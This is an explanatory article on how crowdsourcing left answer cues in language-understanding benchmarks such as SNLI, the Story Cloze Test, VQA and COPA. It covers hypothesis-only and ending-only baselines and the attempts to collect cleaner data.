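# How dataset creation left answer cues in language-understanding benchmarks: ROCStories, SNLI and hypothesis-only baselines

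## Three benchmark tasks, and how collecting data can give away the answers

An annotation artifact is a pattern in a dataset that comes from how people created the data and that predicts the right answer without the reasoning the task is meant to test. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers in natural language processing found such patterns in several of the best-known benchmarks of language understanding, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers, used to compare programs. Simple programs could often pick the right ending of a story without reading the story, or judge whether a second sentence follows from a first without seeing the first. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that surface features of the wording still give away answers in TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat popular falsehoods, and to varying degrees in other current evaluations.

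One of the affected benchmarks is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, SNLI for short. Its items ask whether a sentence is true, given the caption of a photograph. Crowd workers wrote these three sentences about a single caption:

- "There are at least three people on a loading dock."
- "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family."
- "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

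For each caption in SNLI, workers wrote one sentence that is definitely true if the caption is, one that might be true, and one that is definitely false. In an example from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, the caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock. A reader can make a good guess at which sentence is which before seeing this caption. The true sentence uses "at least three people", and leaving out who they are is an easy way to write something that must be true. The sentence that might be true adds a motive, her family, that isn't in the caption. The false sentence contains "not". Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) chose this example to show all three habits at once, so it is tidier than most. Still, a classifier that read only the workers' sentences labelled about two thirds of SNLI's test items correctly,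 while always giving the most common label gets about one third right.

### The tasks

SNLI is a dataset for natural language inference (NLI), in which a program receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", and is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick". Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) used these examples in their instructions to workers, as described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They built SNLI by crowdsourcing, paying many people online for small pieces of work. Each worker saw a photograph's caption, but not the photograph, and wrote one sentence for each of the three labels. About 2,500 people produced 570,152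 sentence pairs, roughly a hundred times more than any earlier resource of its type.

In the Story Cloze Test, a program reads four sentences of a story and chooses between two endings. In one item, a college student called Karen happily goes to an exhilarating concert with her new roommate, and the endings are "Karen became good friends with her roommate" and "Karen hated her roommate". Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues built the test from ROCStories, their collection of about 50,000 five-sentence stories by crowd workers (*A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*, 2016). They removed the last sentence from 13,500 of the stories and paid workers to write one right and one wrong ending for each, both of which had to make sense in isolation. Three more workers checked each completed story, and 3,742 items remained.

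The designers wanted items that nobody could answer without the story, and they tested for one shortcut. A program that used search-engine hits to pick the ending with the more common event got 52% of the test items right, hardly better than the 51% for always picking the first ending. In 2017, other researchers found shortcuts that this test had missed.

In reading comprehension, the third format, a program answers a question about a passage by writing its own answer, marking part of the text, or choosing from a list. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes an imagined history exam question about how many elephants Hannibal had in his army, with 19, 34 and 40 as the options. This would be a reading-comprehension item if the program were also given the textbook chapter. Without the chapter, it is a plain multiple-choice question, which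 the program has to answer from what it already knows.

### Why an ordinary test set misses the problem

Researchers normally divide a dataset into a training set, from which a program learns, and a test set, which they hold back until they score it. Bowman and colleagues put each original caption in only one part of SNLI, so a program cannot do well on the test by remembering captions. But workers from the same pool wrote the hypotheses in both parts, following the same instructions. If people who need a false sentence tend to use "not", they do so in both sets. A program that has learned to answer "contradiction" whenever a hypothesis contains "not" will then do about as well on new items as on old ones, and researchers could mistake its score for evidence of understanding.

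Geirhos and colleagues show the same thing with a toy experiment. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the objects changed corners, because it had learned to use location instead of shape. Testing it on more pictures with the original layout would not have revealed this, since location and shape give the same answers there.

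The usual yardstick, the majority baseline, doesn't help either. It is the accuracy a program would get by always giving the most frequent label, and a score means little without it. The majority baseline is 34% on SNLI and 85% on Add-one RTE, a smaller NLI dataset about adjectives and nouns, so a program that scores 85% on Add-one RTE may have learned nothing. Bowman and colleagues used a majority figure to convey how difficult their task was. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) doubted that it conveys this, and some notation shows why they were right.

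Write P(l) for the share of items with label l. The majority baseline is simply the largest P(l). Now take a program that sees only the hypothesis h. The best it can do is to choose, for every h, the label with the largest P(l | h), the share of that label among items with that hypothesis. Its accuracy is the average of these maxima:

Σ P(h) · max P(l | h), summed over all hypotheses h, with the maximum taken over the labels l.

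This accuracy can never be lower than the majority baseline, and it can be far higher. Asking for one sentence per label balanced P(l) in SNLI, but it did not limit how skewed P(l | h) could be.

*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) made this argument about visual question answering, where a program answers a question about an image. In VQA, a widely used dataset for the task, the answer is "yes" for 98% of the questions that begin "Is there a clock" and "no" for 69% of those that begin "Is the man standing". Opposite skews like these can cancel out in the overall count of answers, but a program can still use each one.

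A partial-input baseline measures what the majority baseline leaves out. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the procedure in four steps:

1. Decide which part of the input to keep.
2. Cut every example in the training set and the test set down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Score it on the reduced test set.

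The model is named after the part of the input it keeps, so it is called hypothesis-only in NLI, ending-only for stories, and question-only, passage-only or choices-only in question answering. If the task needs the missing part, the model should do no better than the majority baseline. When it does better, the remaining text contains at least one cue, meaning a single observable feature, such as a word or the text's length, that carries part of an artifact. This result doesn't show whether a model that sees the full input relies on the cue.

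Reading through the data is a poor substitute for this test. Feng and colleagues point out that people judge examples one at a time, while an artifact is visible only across many examples. A single "not" in a false sentence doesn't stand out. The test takes little effort to run, and researchers have applied it well beyond its original tasks. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) audits a fake-news corpus using probes given only an article's metadata, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies the same kind of baseline to benchmarks about the failures of AI agents.

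### Writing habits, facts about the world, and wrong labels

A question-only model can succeed because of careless data collection or for unrelated reasons, and VQA has clear examples of both. The people who wrote its questions could see the image, and they asked whether there was a clock tower in the picture only when there was one. As a result, answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" scores 87%, according to Goyal and colleagues. The writing task, not anything about the world, made "yes" the usual answer, and a different task could have avoided this.

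Some answer cues also hold outside the dataset. *VQA* (2015), the paper that introduced the VQA dataset, notes that one can answer "yellow" to "What color is the banana?" without the image. Bananas are mostly yellow in the world too, so a program that has picked up this cue has learned something true. Poliak and colleagues found a similar cue in an NLI dataset about the properties of participants in events. Their hypothesis-only model correctly predicted that experts were sentient and that a campaign was not. They regarded this as a different category of bias, and "not strictly wrong" for a program that is supposed to understand language, though such items still don't test whether the program can use a premise.

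The line between the two is not always sharp. One of Bowman and colleagues' classifiers, trained on only 100 SNLI pairs, learned to associate "playing" in a premise with "outside" in a hypothesis. Most scenes in the captions are outdoors because of the photographs behind the corpus, and the association would mislead a program given text about a chess club. Choosing the source material is part of creating a dataset, so it seems right to count this as an artifact even though no worker's habit produced it.

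Wrong labels are a third problem, easily confused with artifacts. Bowman and colleagues had four more workers label 56,951 of their pairs. In 6.8% of cases the consensus went against the label the writer had intended, and in another 2% there was no consensus. Some of these cases are plain mistakes, but in others competent readers disagree. One pair has a caption about a smiling woman in costume with an umbrella and the hypothesis "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella". Three of its five labels were neutral, one was entailment and one was contradiction. More labelling can correct a wrong label but can't remove an artifact because, as Gururangan and colleagues stress, artifacts do not make any particular example incorrect. The sentence about the woman not taking money for her sticks is a fair contradiction of its caption, but too many other contradictions also use negation.

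### Who writes the hypothesis, and when

How easily a cue gets into a dataset depends partly on whether the text or the label comes first. Poliak and colleagues sorted ten NLI datasets on this basis.

MultiNLI, the successor to SNLI, takes its premises from sources such as fiction, letters and telephone speech. Both datasets are elicited, meaning that a person writes each hypothesis to fit a given label. The writer knows the label while choosing the words, so any habit of phrasing can become associated with a label.

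In judged data, the pair exists before anyone labels it. SciTail, for instance, turned school science questions and their answers into statements, matched these automatically with sentences from science texts, and only then asked workers whether one followed from the other. This way, no one writes a sentence to fit a label. The data may still contain answer cues, since the rules that generate the pairs can leave traces of their own.

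Recast data come from automatically converting a dataset built for another purpose. For example, a pronoun-resolution dataset has the sentence "People raise dogs because they are obedient". Replacing "they" with "dogs" gives an entailed hypothesis, and replacing it with "people" gives one that is not entailed. The conversion rule can reveal the label. In FrameNet Plus, another recast dataset, the rule for making non-entailed hypotheses swaps in an unsuitable word and can produce sentences like "That is the way the system creations", so bad grammar becomes a sign that a hypothesis is not entailed.

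### Earlier warnings

Researchers were using simple models to examine their own benchmarks some years before anyone trained a hypothesis-only model on SNLI. From 2005, the Recognizing Textual Entailment challenges gave competing teams a few hundred premise-hypothesis pairs at a time. Poliak and colleagues cite Bill MacCartney, who in 2009 evaluated the first three challenges with a bag-of-words model, which compares the words of the two sentences and ignores their order. By that measure, the second test was roughly 4% easier than the first, and the third roughly 9% easier, so some of the apparent progress from year to year came from easier tests. MacCartney's model saw the premise as well as the hypothesis, so it was not a partial-input baseline.

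Work on single words came closer to the hypothesis-only problem, in which a program can often answer from the hypothesis alone. In lexical inference, a program gets two words and decides, for example, whether the second is a hypernym, or broader term, for the first, as "animal" is for "dog". Gururangan and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which Omer Levy and others found that trained models relied heavily on prototypical hypernyms. These words are the broader term so often in a dataset that a program can answer yes whenever it sees them, whatever the other word is.

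The fullest early evidence came from questions about images. In *Ask Your Neurons* (2015), a model given only the questions from the DAQUAR dataset got 17.2% right, compared with 19.4% for the best model that was also given the images. People guessing without the images got 7.9%. They surely had more common sense than the model, so the model's lead over them must have come largely from learning which answers tend to be correct in this dataset.

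Jabri, Joulin and van der Maaten (2016), in *Revisiting Visual Question Answering Baselines*, removed the question as well. On Visual7W, where each question has four options and chance is 25%, a model given only the options scored 52.9%, compared with 67.1% when it was also given the question and image. They also tested how well training on VQA transferred to Visual7W. A model given the options and the image scored 63.8% on Visual7W when trained on that dataset, but 29.4%, close to chance, when trained on VQA. Both datasets use images from the same collection, but their wrong options were made differently. People wrote them for each question in Visual7W, while VQA's designers drew them at random from a fixed set. Evidently, much of what the model had learned about answers applied only to options made in the same way.

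Goyal and colleagues tried to repair VQA. For each question, they asked workers to find a similar image for which the answer was different, so that a program that ignored the images would get one of the two wrong. Workers found no such image for 22% of the questions. Even so, the accuracy of a question-only model trained on the original data fell from 48.2% to 41.4%, and that of the strongest full model fell from 60.4% to 54.2%, which is good evidence that the full model had also been relying on the questions. Retrained on the new data, the question-only model still reached 43.0%, against 24.0% for always answering "yes". Some of that advantage is harmless, because anyone can infer from a question about colour that the answer is a colour.

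## Telling right from wrong story endings without the story

Mostafazadeh and colleagues designed the Story Cloze Test to replace the narrative cloze test, on which programs could do very well without any knowledge of how stories go. In the older test, a program was given a chain of events involving one character, with one event missing, and ranked candidates for the gap. Ranking them by how common the events are, which always puts "X said" near the top, was enough for a very good score. The designers wrote that any model that scored well on the new test would be showing "some level of deeper story understanding". About a year later, two research groups reported scores above 72% for programs that were not given the stories.

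### Three writing jobs

ROCStories, the collection of whole stories, came first. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, 932 workers wrote the 49,255 stories of the first release for an average of 26 cents per story. They chose their own topics, but each story had to be realistic, with a clear beginning and end and nothing irrelevant in between. It had to have five sentences of at most 70 characters each. Workers first had to show, on five sample stories, that they could recognise an acceptable one.

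For the test items, 282 workers wrote the pairs of endings, at 10 cents a pair. Each ending had to involve at least one character from the story. In one story, Jim runs up a $10,000 debt on his first credit card and realises he has been foolish. The right ending is "Jim decided to devise a plan for repayment", and the wrong one is "Jim decided to open another credit card".

Three raters then gave each completed story a score of −1, 0 or 1. The designers kept an item only if all three gave 1 to the version with the right ending and 0 to the version with the wrong one. They split the remaining items equally into a validation set, for adjusting programs, and a test set.

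ROCStories and the Story Cloze Test contain endings from three writing tasks. Some people finished a story of their own (the original endings). Others finished a stranger's story twice, once sensibly (the right endings) and once in a way that didn't fit (the wrong endings). The training stories have only original endings, so a program trained in the intended way is given no wrong endings before it is tested.

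### Why the checks missed the difference

Having one person write both endings was sensible, because a program could otherwise have learned to recognise workers who wrote mostly right or mostly wrong ones. But the same person may still write differently when asked for a wrong ending. The raters were unlikely to notice such differences, because they judged whole stories for coherence, one at a time.

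The designers also tried nine baseline programs, which scored between 47.8% and 58.5% on the test set. Eight compared the ending with the story, for instance by counting shared words or measuring how close the two were in a vector space. The search-engine baseline ignored the story and used only the ending's main verb and the people and things attached to it. None of the nine was trained on examples of wrong endings, since the training stories had none and the designers used the validation set only for tuning. The programs therefore couldn't have learned that wrong endings tend to look different from right ones.

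Two of the nine baselines chose the ending whose sentiment, positive or negative, best matched the whole story or its last sentence, and got 49.2% and 52.2% respectively. Bugert, Puzikov and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Data Generation Methods for the Story Cloze Test*, read through 200 items and noticed that the right ending was often the happier one. A program that ignored the story and always chose the happier ending got 60.2% on the test set, more than the best of the nine baselines.

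### A classifier that sees only the ending

Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, set out to learn whether a writing job affects how people write. The Story Cloze Test suited them because its three kinds of ending differ in the job and in little else. Their classifier handles one ending at a time, as follows:

1. Count the words in the ending.
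2. Replace every noun, verb, adjective and adverb with a tag for its part of speech, leave the other words as they are, and record each run of one to five items (a word n-gram).
3. Record each run of four characters in the text (a character 4-gram).
4. Drop the runs that occur fewer than five times in the training data, and scale all the values to lie between 0 and 1.
5. Feed the values to a logistic regression.

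A logistic regression gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted values and turns the sum into a probability:

P(right | ending) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ wᵢxᵢ)),

where xᵢ is the value of feature i, wᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. Training sets the weights so that right endings get high probabilities and wrong endings get low ones.

In one story, Kathy buys a pair of shoes for $300. The right ending is "She felt buyer's remorse after the purchase", and the wrong one is "Kathy hated buying shoes". After the second step, the wrong ending consists of a start symbol, a proper noun, a past-tense verb, an "-ing" form, a plural noun and a full stop. This removes the names and meanings but keeps the sentence's grammatical structure.

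The training stories had no wrong endings, so Schwartz and colleagues trained their classifier on the validation set instead, using 3,366 endings to fit the weights and 374 for tuning. They tested it on all 3,742 endings in the test set. The classifier told right from wrong endings 64.5% of the time, original from right endings 68.5%, and original from wrong endings 75.6%. Guessing would get 50% in each comparison.

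The 68.5% for original versus right endings is perhaps the most revealing of these results, because both kinds of ending fit their stories, so incoherence can't distinguish them. They differ in whether the writer was finishing their own story or someone else's. Original endings are longer, averaging 11 words compared with 8.75 for right endings, and have more exclamation marks. Right and wrong endings are much closer in length (wrong ones average 8.47 words), so the classifier had to use other cues to tell them apart.

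Among the features the classifier weighted most heavily, adjectives, "and", and "to" followed by a verb counted towards a right ending. Starting with a proper noun, ending with a common noun and using an "-ing" form counted towards a wrong one. "Kathy hated buying shoes" starts with a proper noun and uses an "-ing" form, while the right ending has only the common noun at the end. No single feature is strong evidence. Well over half of all the endings in the comparison start with a proper noun, and the classifier reached its 64.5% by adding up many weak tendencies. Large weights are also an uncertain guide to importance because logistic regression can give them to rare features, so Schwartz and colleagues listed only features found in at least 5% of endings.

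They describe what the classifier picks up as style, meaning characteristics of writing that do not depend on content, but not all of its features fully fit that description. The second step hides the content words, but the character runs can still contain parts of them, or a whole four-letter word such as "hate". The classifier got 61.2% using only runs of words and 63.9% using only runs of characters. The 61.2% is better evidence about style, since some of the accuracy above that may come from vocabulary.

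### From single endings to pairs

The actual test is easier than labelling endings one by one, because each item pairs one right ending with one wrong one. Schwartz and colleagues kept the classifier's labels if they differed, and if both endings got the same label, they reversed the one assigned with the lower probability. This amounts to choosing the ending to which the classifier gave the higher probability of being right, and it got 72.4% of the test items correct.

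An idealised calculation shows how accuracy can rise from 64.5% to near this figure without any new information. Suppose that the classifier's scores are normally distributed with mean m for right endings and −m for wrong ones, with standard deviation s in both cases, and that it labels an ending "right" if the score is above zero. Its accuracy on single endings is then Φ(m/s), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Since Φ(0.372) = 0.645, m/s is 0.372.

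With a pair, the choice is correct if the right ending has the higher score. If the two scores are independent, the difference between them has mean 2m and standard deviation √2·s, and the accuracy is

Φ(2m / (√2·s)) = Φ(√2 × 0.372) = Φ(0.526) ≈ 0.70.

The two scores probably aren't independent, because the same person wrote both endings about the same story. A worker who likes to start sentences with a name will tend to do so in both endings, which lowers both scores, and subtracting one score from the other cancels the effect. If the correlation between the scores is ρ, the accuracy becomes Φ(0.526 / √(1 − ρ)), which reaches 72.4% when ρ is about 0.22. This is only an illustration, as real scores need not be normal and nobody reported the correlation. But it suggests that having one worker write both endings, which was supposed to keep differences between writers from helping a classifier,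 may have made the wrong ending easier to spot.

### What the story adds

Schwartz and colleagues also built a program that uses the story in the way the designers intended. It is a language model, a neural network that estimates how probable each next word of a text is, and they trained it on the original stories, which by then numbered about 100,000. For each item, it chose the ending with the higher value of

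p(ending | story) / p(ending).

The numerator alone gave only 55% accuracy. A bland sentence like "He was happy" is fairly probable after almost any story and can score higher than a less common sentence that fits better. Dividing by the probability of the ending on its own corrects for this and raised accuracy to 67.7%. The language model had never trained on wrong endings, so it could not have learned how people write them. Its score is decent evidence that the stories help, even though the classifier that didn't see the stories did better.

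Schwartz and colleagues got their best result by combining the features of the endings with three from a language model: the logarithms of the ending's probability given the story, its probability without the story, and the ratio of the two. The classifier then got 75.2%, the best published result at the time. That was 2.8 points more than with the endings alone, or about 52 of the 1,871 test items. Some of this gain may not come from the story, since the second feature depends only on the ending.

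A neural network with no hand-made features gave similar results. In *Pay Attention to the Ending*, Cai, Tu and Gimpel (2017) also ignored the training stories and trained on the validation set. Their network scores each ending, and training penalises it unless the right ending scores at least 1 higher than the wrong one. It got 74.7% with the story and 72.5% without, a difference of about 41 items. They concluded that any meaningful system for the task must beat the best ending-only program. By this standard, a score of 72% is not evidence of story understanding, even though it is 21 points above the majority baseline.

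Mihaylov and Frank (2017), in *Story Cloze Ending Selection Baselines and Data Examination*, found a similarly small gain from adding the story. Their linear classifier, which used averages of word vectors, scored 70.7% with only the endings and 72.4% with the story as well. The same kind of classifier scored 58.2% using only measures of how similar each ending was to the story.

Srinivasan, Arora and Riedl (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test*, varied how much of the story their network received. It chose the right ending 72.6% of the time with no story, 76.5% with only the fourth sentence and 71.6% with all four sentences. They ran the full-story version once and averaged five runs of the others, so the 1-point drop from adding the whole story may be noise. The gain from adding only the fourth sentence is larger, at 3.9 points. One explanation they suggest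 is that the workers mainly looked at that sentence when they wrote the endings, in which case the earlier sentences would add little.

### What gives the endings away

To find out what their network might be using, Cai and colleagues tried four simple rules on the endings alone. For the last rule, they built a trigram model from the original endings. This model estimates the probability of each word from the two words before it.

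| Rule | Pairs the rule applies to | Accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the ending with the more positive sentiment | 65.9% | 58.7% |
| Choose the ending with fewer negation words, such as "not" and "never" | 20.7% | 55.4% |
| Choose the longer ending | 100% | 53.2% |
| Choose the ending with the higher probability under the trigram model | 100% | 54.6% |

The negation rule's overall accuracy is only 55.4% because the rule rarely applies. If the other pairs are guessed at random, the rule is correct for about 76% of the pairs it applies to. The same calculation gives about 63% for the sentiment rule. Common words show a similar pattern, with "great", "new" and "found" among the 50 most frequent words only in the right endings, and "not", "never" and "hated" only in the wrong ones.

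None of the rules comes near the network's 72.5%. The network's scores correlated at 0.214 with sentiment, 0.135 with the trigram model's probabilities and 0.047 with length. Cai and colleagues inferred from this that the network may be recognising positive sentiment. That seems fair, but correlations this low leave most of what it learned unexplained.

They also gave 100 pairs of endings from the validation set to one native English speaker who knew the task, and asked him to pick the more likely ending in each. He was right on 78. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so his score is not clearly different from the network's.

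Some of his 78 correct choices depended on what is likely to happen in the world, not on how people write wrong endings. In one pair, the endings were "the glasses fixed his headaches immediately" and "the optometrist gave him comfortable sneakers". Optometrists don't give out sneakers, so completely rewording both sentences would not make the choice any harder. In another, he preferred "I practice all the time now" to "I hope I drop the batons", because hardly anyone hopes to drop a baton. Cai and colleagues grant that such pairs still test a kind of common sense, though people can answer them without the story.

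The designers had used their search-engine baseline to check for pairs like these, but counting search results for a verb with its subject and object is a crude way to judge whether an event is plausible. A person's score on the endings alone therefore reflects both the writers' habits and the person's knowledge of the world. The same is true of a neural network that has access to the words.

### An artifact, or how people end stories?

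A 2017 workshop held a competition on the test. Mostafazadeh, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *LSDSem 2017 Shared Task*, report that eight teams took part, with scores from 60.4% to 75.2%, and that Schwartz and colleagues won with the combined system. The organisers called the 72.4% for endings alone "remarkably good" and left open whether the classifier had found an artifact of how they created the test or something general about how stories end.

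Flor and Somasundaran (2017), in *Sentiment Analysis and Lexical Cohesion for the Story Cloze Task*, argued that following the sentiment is part of understanding a story. In a short story where everything goes well, a sudden bad ending is incoherent unless a word like "unfortunately" prepares the reader for it. Their program chose the ending whose sentiment matched the story, with a measure of word association as a fallback, and scored 62.0%. The argument is reasonable, but Bugert and colleagues scored 60.2% by choosing the happier ending without looking at the story. The comparison is rough because the two programs measured sentiment differently, but most of the benefit of sentiment in this test seems to be available without the story.

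An experiment that Srinivasan and colleagues ran for another purpose helps answer the organisers' question. They also trained their no-story network on ROCStories, using real endings as positive examples and random sentences from other stories as negative ones. This training data contained no endings written to be wrong, so the network could learn at most what final sentences tend to look like. It still chose the right ending 60.8% of the time. The same network scored 72.6% when trained on the right and wrong endings of the validation set. Both explanations therefore seem partly correct. Some of the success comes from right endings sounding more like endings, but the network did much better when it was trained on examples of how workers in this project wrote wrong ones.

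Schwartz and colleagues suggest that the workers wrote differently because the task put them in a different mental state. They point to research showing that deceptive writing is mentally demanding and tends to have shorter sentences, fewer pronouns and more negative language than truthful writing. Wrong endings differ from right ones in the same three ways, though the difference in length is small. Right endings also have more adjectives, as truthful texts do in one of the studies they cite. They caution that writing a wrong ending is not the same as deceiving someone, and that the idea needs further investigation.

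Nobody measured the workers' mental states, and at least some of the pattern has a more ordinary explanation. The easiest way to write a wrong ending is to reverse what the story leads the reader to expect. In one item, Karen goes to a wonderful concert with her roommate, and in the wrong ending she "hated her roommate". In another, Gina runs out to the car to look for her lost phone, and in the wrong ending she no longer wants it. Such reversals produce negation and negative verbs, much as SNLI workers produced false sentences by adding "not". They don't explain as well why wrong endings more often start with a name, so both explanations may be partly right.

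The organisers guessed that systems relying on the quirks of this test would do worse on new items than systems that modelled the language and the story. They could check this once they had collected a second set of endings. Schwartz and colleagues thought better instructions might reduce the problem, because their classifier got only 53.2% on COPA, an earlier test whose writers had been told to keep their sentences brief and plain.

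### Later scores and present use

Stronger models scored higher from the endings alone and also gained more from reading the stories. In *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction*, Cui, Che and colleagues (2019) reached 90.1% on the original test with a system built on BERT, a large network already trained on a great deal of ordinary text. From the endings alone, they reached 80.6% with BERT and 75.9% without it. Including the story now added more than nine points, compared with two or three in 2017, so the best systems no longer relied almost entirely on the endings. The ending-only score of 80.6% also means that earlier programs had missed some of the cues.

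Researchers still use the test. *GSLM2* (2026), a paper on language models for speech, uses a spoken version of 1,871 items, with their original wrong endings, to test "causal, temporal, and discourse-level understanding". *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) measures narrative common sense with XStoryCloze, which extends the English test to other languages.

The procedure in *GSLM2* gives a model less opportunity to exploit cues in the endings. The model scores both complete stories and picks the one with the higher score. It needs no training on labelled right and wrong endings, from which the 2017 classifiers learned their cues. A model could still favour an ending merely because it is a more probable sentence, but that alone may help only modestly. Cai and colleagues' trigram model, which was trained without labelled endings and had no access to the stories, got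 54.6%.

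## Collecting the story endings again under stricter instructions

In *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018) tried two ways of repairing the test by collecting new endings under better instructions. The group included Nasrin Mostafazadeh, first author of the paper that introduced the test. They ran the same ending-only classifier on the old and new endings, so their results also indicate how far instructions can change the way people write wrong endings.

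### What separated the old endings

They first compared the right and wrong endings in the original test. Right endings were slightly longer, as others had found. VADER, a program that scores sentiment, rated right endings clearly more positive (0.146 on average, against 0.011 for wrong endings), but a sentiment program from Stanford scored the two almost the same (2.04 against 2.02). Two measures of grammatical complexity showed no reliable difference.

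Counts of short sequences of words and characters turned up more cues. Others had already noticed names and negation in wrong endings. Both appear in the wrong ending of an item in which Ramona hates her job, searches the want ads and sets up an interview. That ending is "Ramona had no reason to want to change jobs anymore", and the right one is "She was offered the new job at a higher salary". The counts showed that wrong endings also mentioned pizza surprisingly often. Sharma and colleagues suspect that workers replaced an object in the right ending with the first common thing that came to mind.

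Sharma and colleagues then built EndingReg, a logistic regression much like Schwartz and colleagues' 2017 classifier. It used the ending's length, its VADER sentiment score, one of the complexity measures, and runs of words, part-of-speech tags and characters. Trained on the original validation set, it got 71.5% on the original test. Runs of words alone gave 69.7%, while length, sentiment and complexity together gave only 50.3%, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that wording was the main problem. The 50.3% is odd, though, because Cai and colleagues had got 58.7% on the same test just by choosing the more positive ending. Sentiment may therefore matter more than this result suggests.

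### Two ways to ask for a wrong ending

Sharma and colleagues collected 5,000 new five-sentence stories, using the original prompts, and tried two methods of getting wrong endings for them.

In the first, a worker read four sentences and wrote a right and a wrong ending, as before, but with three new limits. Both endings had to stay within the story's subject area and differ in length by at most two words, and their tone should be similar where possible.

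In the second, workers saw the whole story and changed its last sentence so the story no longer made sense. The new sentence had to make sense by itself and stay within three words of the original length. Workers could not simply put "not" in front of a verb or a description.

In the second method, different people write the two endings, which removes one of the original safeguards. This could have made the endings easier to tell apart, because Schwartz and colleagues had found that wrong endings were easier to distinguish from the last sentences of people's own stories than from right endings that workers wrote for someone else's. But an edited sentence can keep much of the original's wording and grammar, so the second writer's habits have less influence on it.

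EndingReg scored 70.9% on endings from the first method and 69.5% on those from the second. On a test the size of the original, the margin of error is about 2 points either way, so neither score is clearly below 71.5%. Asking workers to match length, topic and tone had almost no effect on what this classifier could detect.

Sharma and colleagues preferred the second method and filtered its results much as the original test had been filtered. They kept an item only if three workers all confirmed both its right and its wrong ending. The remaining 3,142 items, split equally into a validation set and a test set, became version 1.5 of the Story Cloze Test.

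### What changed in version 1.5

The best earlier program was cogcomp, by Snigdha Chaturvedi, Haoruo Peng and Dan Roth. It uses both the story and the ending. Its features measure whether the sequence of events is plausible, how the sentiment develops and whether the topic stays consistent. The table compares it with EndingReg and a simple program that picks an ending by comparing word vectors.

| | Original test | New endings, first method | New endings, second method | Version 1.5 |
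|---|---|---|---|---|
| EndingReg (endings only) | 71.5% | 70.9% | 69.5% | 64.4% |
| cogcomp | 77.6% | 64.9% | 64.1% | 60.8% |
| Word vectors | 53.9% | – | – | 59.4% |
| People | 100% | – | – | 100% |

EndingReg lost 7 points in all, but only 2 of them before the filtering. It is unclear why filtering would account for the other 5, since the raters judged whether stories made sense and were not looking for cues. Sharma and colleagues do not state whether they retrained EndingReg on the new endings. If they reused the weights trained on the old ones, some of the drop could have occurred only because the cues had changed, and a retrained classifier might have found others.

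Cogcomp fell much further, by almost 17 points. Sharma and colleagues took this to mean that it had picked up the biases of the original endings instead of understanding the stories. That explanation doesn't fit easily with their results for the first method, where cogcomp had already dropped to 64.9% while EndingReg was still at 70.9%, so most of the wording cues must have survived. The first method did change the instructions about topic and tone, and cogcomp measures both. Much of its old score probably came from wrong endings that were gloomier than the right ones or strayed from the subject. Using such differences doesn't necessarily mean failing to understand the story, because an ending in the wrong mood can be a worse ending.

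Other changes to the test could also explain part of the drop. The stories, the writers and the type of wrong ending were all new, and a program tuned to one collection can lose accuracy on another even if it never used an artifact. The word-vector program gained more than 5 points on version 1.5, so the new version is not harder in every respect. Its right endings are the original authors' last sentences, which may share more vocabulary with the rest of the story.

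Retraining on the new data helps separate these explanations. Cui and colleagues trained their BERT-based system on the version 1.5 validation set, and it scored 82.0%, compared with 90.1% on the original test. Given only the endings, it scored 69.1%, compared with 80.6%. The benefit of reading the story therefore grew from 9.5 points to about 13, which is the best evidence that collecting new endings helped.

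The new collection still failed at its main purpose. EndingReg's 64.4% is well above chance, and it was the highest score of any program that Sharma and colleagues tried on version 1.5, including those that used the story. The new endings cut EndingReg's lead over chance by about a third, and the lead of Cui and colleagues' ending-only system by slightly more. Sharma and colleagues called 64.4% high for a model that discards the context, and concluded that other hidden patterns remained. The perfect human score is weak evidence of the repair's quality, because the filtering kept only items on which three people had agreed.

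The new endings also did not make the whole story necessary. When Cui and colleagues removed the fourth sentence, accuracy on version 1.5 fell by 7 points, but removing any one of the first three made almost no difference. In one of their examples, a wrestling match "ended in a tie", which is enough to rule out the ending in which Janet wins the first-place trophy.

### COPA, where the instructions came first

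The Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA) is an older test of common sense about causes and effects. One of its 1,000 questions gives the premise "The girl received a trophy" and asks whether the cause was that she won a spelling bee or made a new friend. In *From Test-Taking to Test-Making*, Roemmele and Gordon (2024) explain how they and their colleagues wrote the items. The wrong alternative should be related to the premise in meaning or time but have no clear causal link to it. Two judges then had to agree with the item writer's answer.

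COPA's writers were also told to avoid proper names and slang, which may help explain why the 2017 story-ending classifier scored only 53.2% on it. Schwartz and colleagues noted that COPA's small size might be partly responsible.

A stronger model found more. Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the alternatives without the premises. It averaged 59.6% on the 500 test questions. To look for the cues, they took every word that appears in exactly one of a question's two alternatives and calculated its productivity:

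productivity of a word = questions where it is in the right alternative / questions where it is in only one alternative.

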